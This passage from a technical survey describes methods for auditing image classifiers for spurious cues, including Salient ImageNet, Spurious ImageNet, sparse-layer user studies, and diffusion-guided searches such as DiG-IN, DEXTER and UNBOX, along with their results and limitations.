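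A machine-learning researcher then looked at the ten images for every ImageNet class, each shown with heatmaps and the five training photographs that score highest on that direction. The researcher marked a direction as spurious if the image mainly showed something other than the class object, the photographs all contained that thing, and the heatmaps were mostly off the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and produced 337 spurious features. A second person checked them and removed the doubtful ones, leaving 322 in 233 classes. The second person reviewed only the marked features, so they could not have found any that the researcher missed.

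The feeder is fully visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs and partly visible in another 15%. That is roughly comparable to the share of smiley faces among the "bullfrog" images in the trojan experiment. Synthesis can therefore reveal a natural cue that most photographs of a class lack, at least when the network is robust and the auditor can compute the directions from the training photographs. None of these examples involves a cue that appears in only a few percent of a class.

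### Checking the cues on real photographs

To confirm that the cues are harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the 9 million photographs in the public OpenImages collection by their score on each spurious direction. They took the photographs that the robust network assigned to the class and kept those without the class object that three ordinary classifiers also mislabelled. For each class they illustrate, between 77 ("hummingbird") and 179 ("freight car") of the top 625 candidates passed. Graffiti made the networks predict "freight car", and plants made them predict "koala". Some photographs of hummingbird feeders show bees, which are also an ImageNet class, but the classifiers still predicted "hummingbird".

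These photographs are better evidence than synthesized images or added noise because they are real and unedited. They prove that the mistake happens, but not how often, because the researchers kept only the ones that fooled the classifiers. To estimate the rate, one would have to photograph, say, 100 feeders without birds and count the wrong labels.

They built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, from 100 of the features, with 75 photographs for each. One of the classes is "dumbbell", so some cue makes classifiers report dumbbells that aren't there. The score for each class is an AUC that measures how well the classifier's confidence separates real photographs of the object from photographs of the cue alone. A classifier that ignores the cue scores 1. The last column shows the score after a repair that sets the positive $\alpha_l$ of the spurious directions to zero.

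| Classifier | Training data | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC | Mean AUC after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-L (CLIP) | 2 billion captioned web images, then ImageNet | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |

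ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet that includes bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus as classes, so training on it penalizes a network for confusing a feeder with a hummingbird. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that spurious features are mainly a problem of the training set. The robust network scored low partly because it was used to help choose the photographs. But another robust ResNet-50 that wasn't used to choose them scored only 0.651, so robust networks may rely on these cues more than ordinary ones do.

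The repair lowered the robust network's accuracy by 0.6 points but did not lower the accuracy of the other networks in the table. It helped the robust network a lot and the ordinary ones only a little, probably because the program has to translate each direction into an ordinary network's neurons.

In both studies, the labellers saw synthesized images, photographs and heatmaps together, and nobody measured how many cues they would have found without the synthesized images. Neuhaus and colleagues think the photographs and directions are in principle enough to identify a spurious feature, and that the synthesized image is most useful for judging how harmful the feature is.

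### What people can tell from the images

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested more directly whether synthesized images help people understand a classifier. They first reduced the number of images a person would need to see. They refitted the classifier's final layer with a penalty on its weights $\beta$:

$$\min_\beta \; L(\beta) + \lambda\Big[\tfrac{1-\rho}{2}\,\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 + \rho\,\lVert\beta\rVert_1\Big]$$

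Here $L$ is the training loss, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\rho$ divides it between the two terms. The second term, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, drives most weights to exactly zero. A ResNet-50 could use 20 to 30 neurons per class instead of 2,048, and its accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

In the first experiment, people saw synthesized images for five of a class's neurons, with their weights, but not the class's name. They then picked which of three photographs they thought the network would score highest for that class. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. People were right 35.6% of the time with the ordinary final layer and 63.0% of the time with the sparse one. When the right photograph came from another class, they still picked it 57.3% of the time with the sparse layer. This figure is more relevant to an auditor because it means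 people could partly predict which wrong objects the network responds to.

Casper and colleagues attribute the weak results with inner neurons in the trojan survey to the network spreading what it has learned over many neurons. The ordinary layer's result, which was close to guessing, fits this explanation.

The second experiment used the sparse network's mistakes. For 26% of them, setting a single neuron to zero would have corrected the label. People saw one such photograph, without any labels, and synthesized images for two neurons. One was the neuron that contributed most to the correct class, and the other was either the neuron that caused the mistake or a random one. People judged that the images for the neuron behind the mistake matched the photograph 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random neuron. In 60.1% of cases, they found those images a better match than the images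 for the neuron that contributed most to the correct class. So people can usually see the pattern in a photograph that misled the network if they are shown images for the right neuron.

Neither experiment asked people to name a bias, but a separate study by Wong and colleagues did, using real photographs instead of synthesized images. For each of 1,000 pairs of classes that share a neuron, participants saw three photographs from each class. They said whether the photographs shared a pattern and, if so, whether it belonged to the objects or their surroundings. Participants found a shared pattern in 20% more cases for the sparse network than for the ordinary one. Wong and colleagues confirmed some of these patterns by editing photographs. Adding water to the background changed the label to "snorkel", and adding a chain-link fence changed it to "ballplayer".

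Wong and colleagues also used a robust network to synthesize the images for both experiments. They note that images from ordinary networks are often hard to interpret, so the 63.0% may not hold for the networks people use.

### Searching with an image generator

A newer method gets clear pictures from ordinary networks by searching only among pictures that a diffusion model can produce. The diffusion model is part of the search, whereas FEUD, an entry in the 2024 competition, used one only to redraw a finished patch.

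*DiG-IN* (2023) steers a diffusion model to study neurons and classifiers. It can show, for example, how four neurons that all respond to some kind of water differ, or how a photograph that CLIP misclassified would have to change to get the right label. It works with any image classifier, while an earlier method for changing a photograph's class needed a robust classifier. Participants in a user study on randomly chosen photographs found *DiG-IN*'s altered images more realistic than the earlier method's and thought they showed the features of the target class better. The study didn't ask participants to find a flaw, and a good generator would be expected to make realistic images that clearly show the target class whatever the classifier has learned.

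*DEXTER* (2025) searches for text. It uses the classifier's weights, but no photographs, to find words that describe what a class output responds to, with a diffusion model turning the words into pictures. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, a group that overlaps with the one behind *DEXTER*, removed the need for the weights as well. Their program sees only the probabilities that the classifier returns, as a customer of an online service would. It looks for the prompt $p$ that maximizes

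$$s(p) = \phi_c\big(G(p)\big)$$

where $G$ is the text-to-image model FLUX.1-schnell and $\phi_c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$.

There is no gradient to follow, so a language model (gpt-oss-120b) rewrites the prompt at each step, starting from "a picture of a random object". The program compares each new score with a moving average of the earlier ones and turns the result into a short instruction. For example, if the score has risen but is still very low, the instruction is to try strong changes to the subject and context. One copy of the language model uses the instruction to criticize the prompt, and another writes the next version. The program also splits each successful prompt into single words, generates a picture from each word alone, and returns the five words whose pictures get the highest class probabilities.

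Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, and a class can take up to 1,000 steps, or a little over four hours. The search ends earlier if the classifier gives the target label to ten pictures in a row, which saves time but may hide flaws. For example, a search for "bullfrog" on the trojaned network would probably end when it reached frogs, long before it reached a smiley face.

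### How the text searches scored

Carnemolla and colleagues tested 30 ImageNet classes, half of which have spurious cues according to Salient ImageNet. They measured how similar in meaning the five words are to the class's name and to keywords from automatic captions of the class's training photographs. The table gives both similarities for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). WWW and CLIP-Dissect, which assign words to neurons, need both the model's weights and a set of photographs.

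| Method | What it needs | Class name, ResNet-50 | Class name, ViT | Photo keywords, ResNet-50 | Photo keywords, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | Weights and photographs | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| WWW | Weights and photographs | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| *DEXTER* | Weights | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| *UNBOX* | Probabilities | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Random words | Nothing | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

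*UNBOX* does well for a method with so little access, but its scores are weak evidence of how well it finds flaws. If a classifier's strongest cue for "snorkel" is water, an accurate list of words will include "water" and score lower than a list of synonyms for "snorkel". Carnemolla and colleagues accept that a low score may reflect a biased classifier and not a poor method. A more direct test would count how many known spurious cues appear among the words. Workers for Salient ImageNet had already marked such cues for 15 of these classes, but Carnemolla and colleagues don't report this count.

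Their test on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, comes closer. Most waterbirds in the training set appear on water, so a network that learns the background fails on the exceptions. An ordinarily trained network was 62.6% accurate on the worst group of photographs. Carnemolla and colleagues ran *UNBOX* from the prompt "a picture of a bird" and had a vision-language model describe the successful pictures. The most frequent descriptions included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. They used these words to sort the training photographs into groups and retrained the network to do well on every group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 88.6%, compared with 89.9% using the true groups and 90.5% using *DEXTER*'s words. The words were good enough to repair the network, but the classifier had only two classes and one well-known flaw, and the retraining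 used the training photographs, which the search does not need.

### What the generator adds on its own

A text-to-image model asked to draw a waterbird will usually draw water too, because its training pictures show waterbirds on water. The word "water" could then appear in the descriptions even if the classifier didn't use the background. One way to check is to run the same search on a classifier trained on birds with shuffled backgrounds and see whether "water" disappears. Carnemolla and colleagues report no such control. The retraining result doesn't settle this, because correct words help repair the classifier whether they came from it or from the generator.

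The single-word test in *UNBOX* is a better safeguard. If a picture generated from the word "water" alone gets a high probability for "snorkel", the water probably caused it, unless the generator added a swimmer with a snorkel. But the program keeps the five best words regardless of their probabilities, and takes them from prompts that reached a probability of only 1%, so a word on the list may have far too little effect to change a label. Carnemolla and colleagues also show heatmaps of the generated pictures to indicate where the classifier's evidence is, but the tests of saliency methods showed that heatmaps can mark a conspicuous object that the network ignores.

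Some of their examples agree with earlier findings from real photographs. They report that pictures of water, waves or sea animals trigger "snorkel" in a ResNet-50, and Wong and colleagues had changed labels to "snorkel" by adding water. They also report that any scene of typing triggers "space bar" in a vision transformer, and "space bar" was one of the three classes for which workers judged all five neurons spurious. This agreement makes it less likely that the cues are artifacts of the generator. Other examples, such as classrooms for "library", have no outside support yet. An auditor could test them by collecting ordinary photographs of classrooms and counting the labels the model assigns, as Neuhaus and colleagues did for feeders, or by pasting in the suspected object, as in a copy/paste attack.

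Generated images can also lack features that a classifier uses. *UNBOX* failed on the class "howler monkey", for which many training photographs show dense foliage. Rewriting the prompt hardly changed the score, and Carnemolla and colleagues think this is because the classifier uses fine textures and shapes in the leaves that are hard to describe in words. Elephant skin and wood grain might cause the same problem.

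*UNBOX* lists human validation among its contributions but describes no study with human participants, so it is unknown whether people would draw the right conclusions from the words it produces.

### Flaws that a search missed

The 160 and 322 features are only those that the two searches found. Neither search has a recognition rate like those of the trojan surveys, because there were no planted flaws to check against. Singla and Feizi say that their set may be incomplete and that their method may miss cues that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender or race.

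Comparing two searches gives some idea of the misses. Of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, 46 had no spurious feature in Salient ImageNet, including "hummingbird", "koala", "freight car" and "dumbbell". Neuhaus and colleagues credit Salient ImageNet with 630 features in 357 classes, presumably in a later version that covers all of ImageNet. If it found 54% of the classes that turned out to have a flaw, and those 100 classes are typical, the total would be about

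$$\frac{357}{0.54} \approx 660$$

of the 1,000 classes. This is a rough guess. The two groups used different definitions, and Neuhaus and colleagues chose their 100 classes partly because they could find photographs for them. Both also relied on robust ResNet-50s, so they probably tended to miss the same cues, which would make the true total higher.
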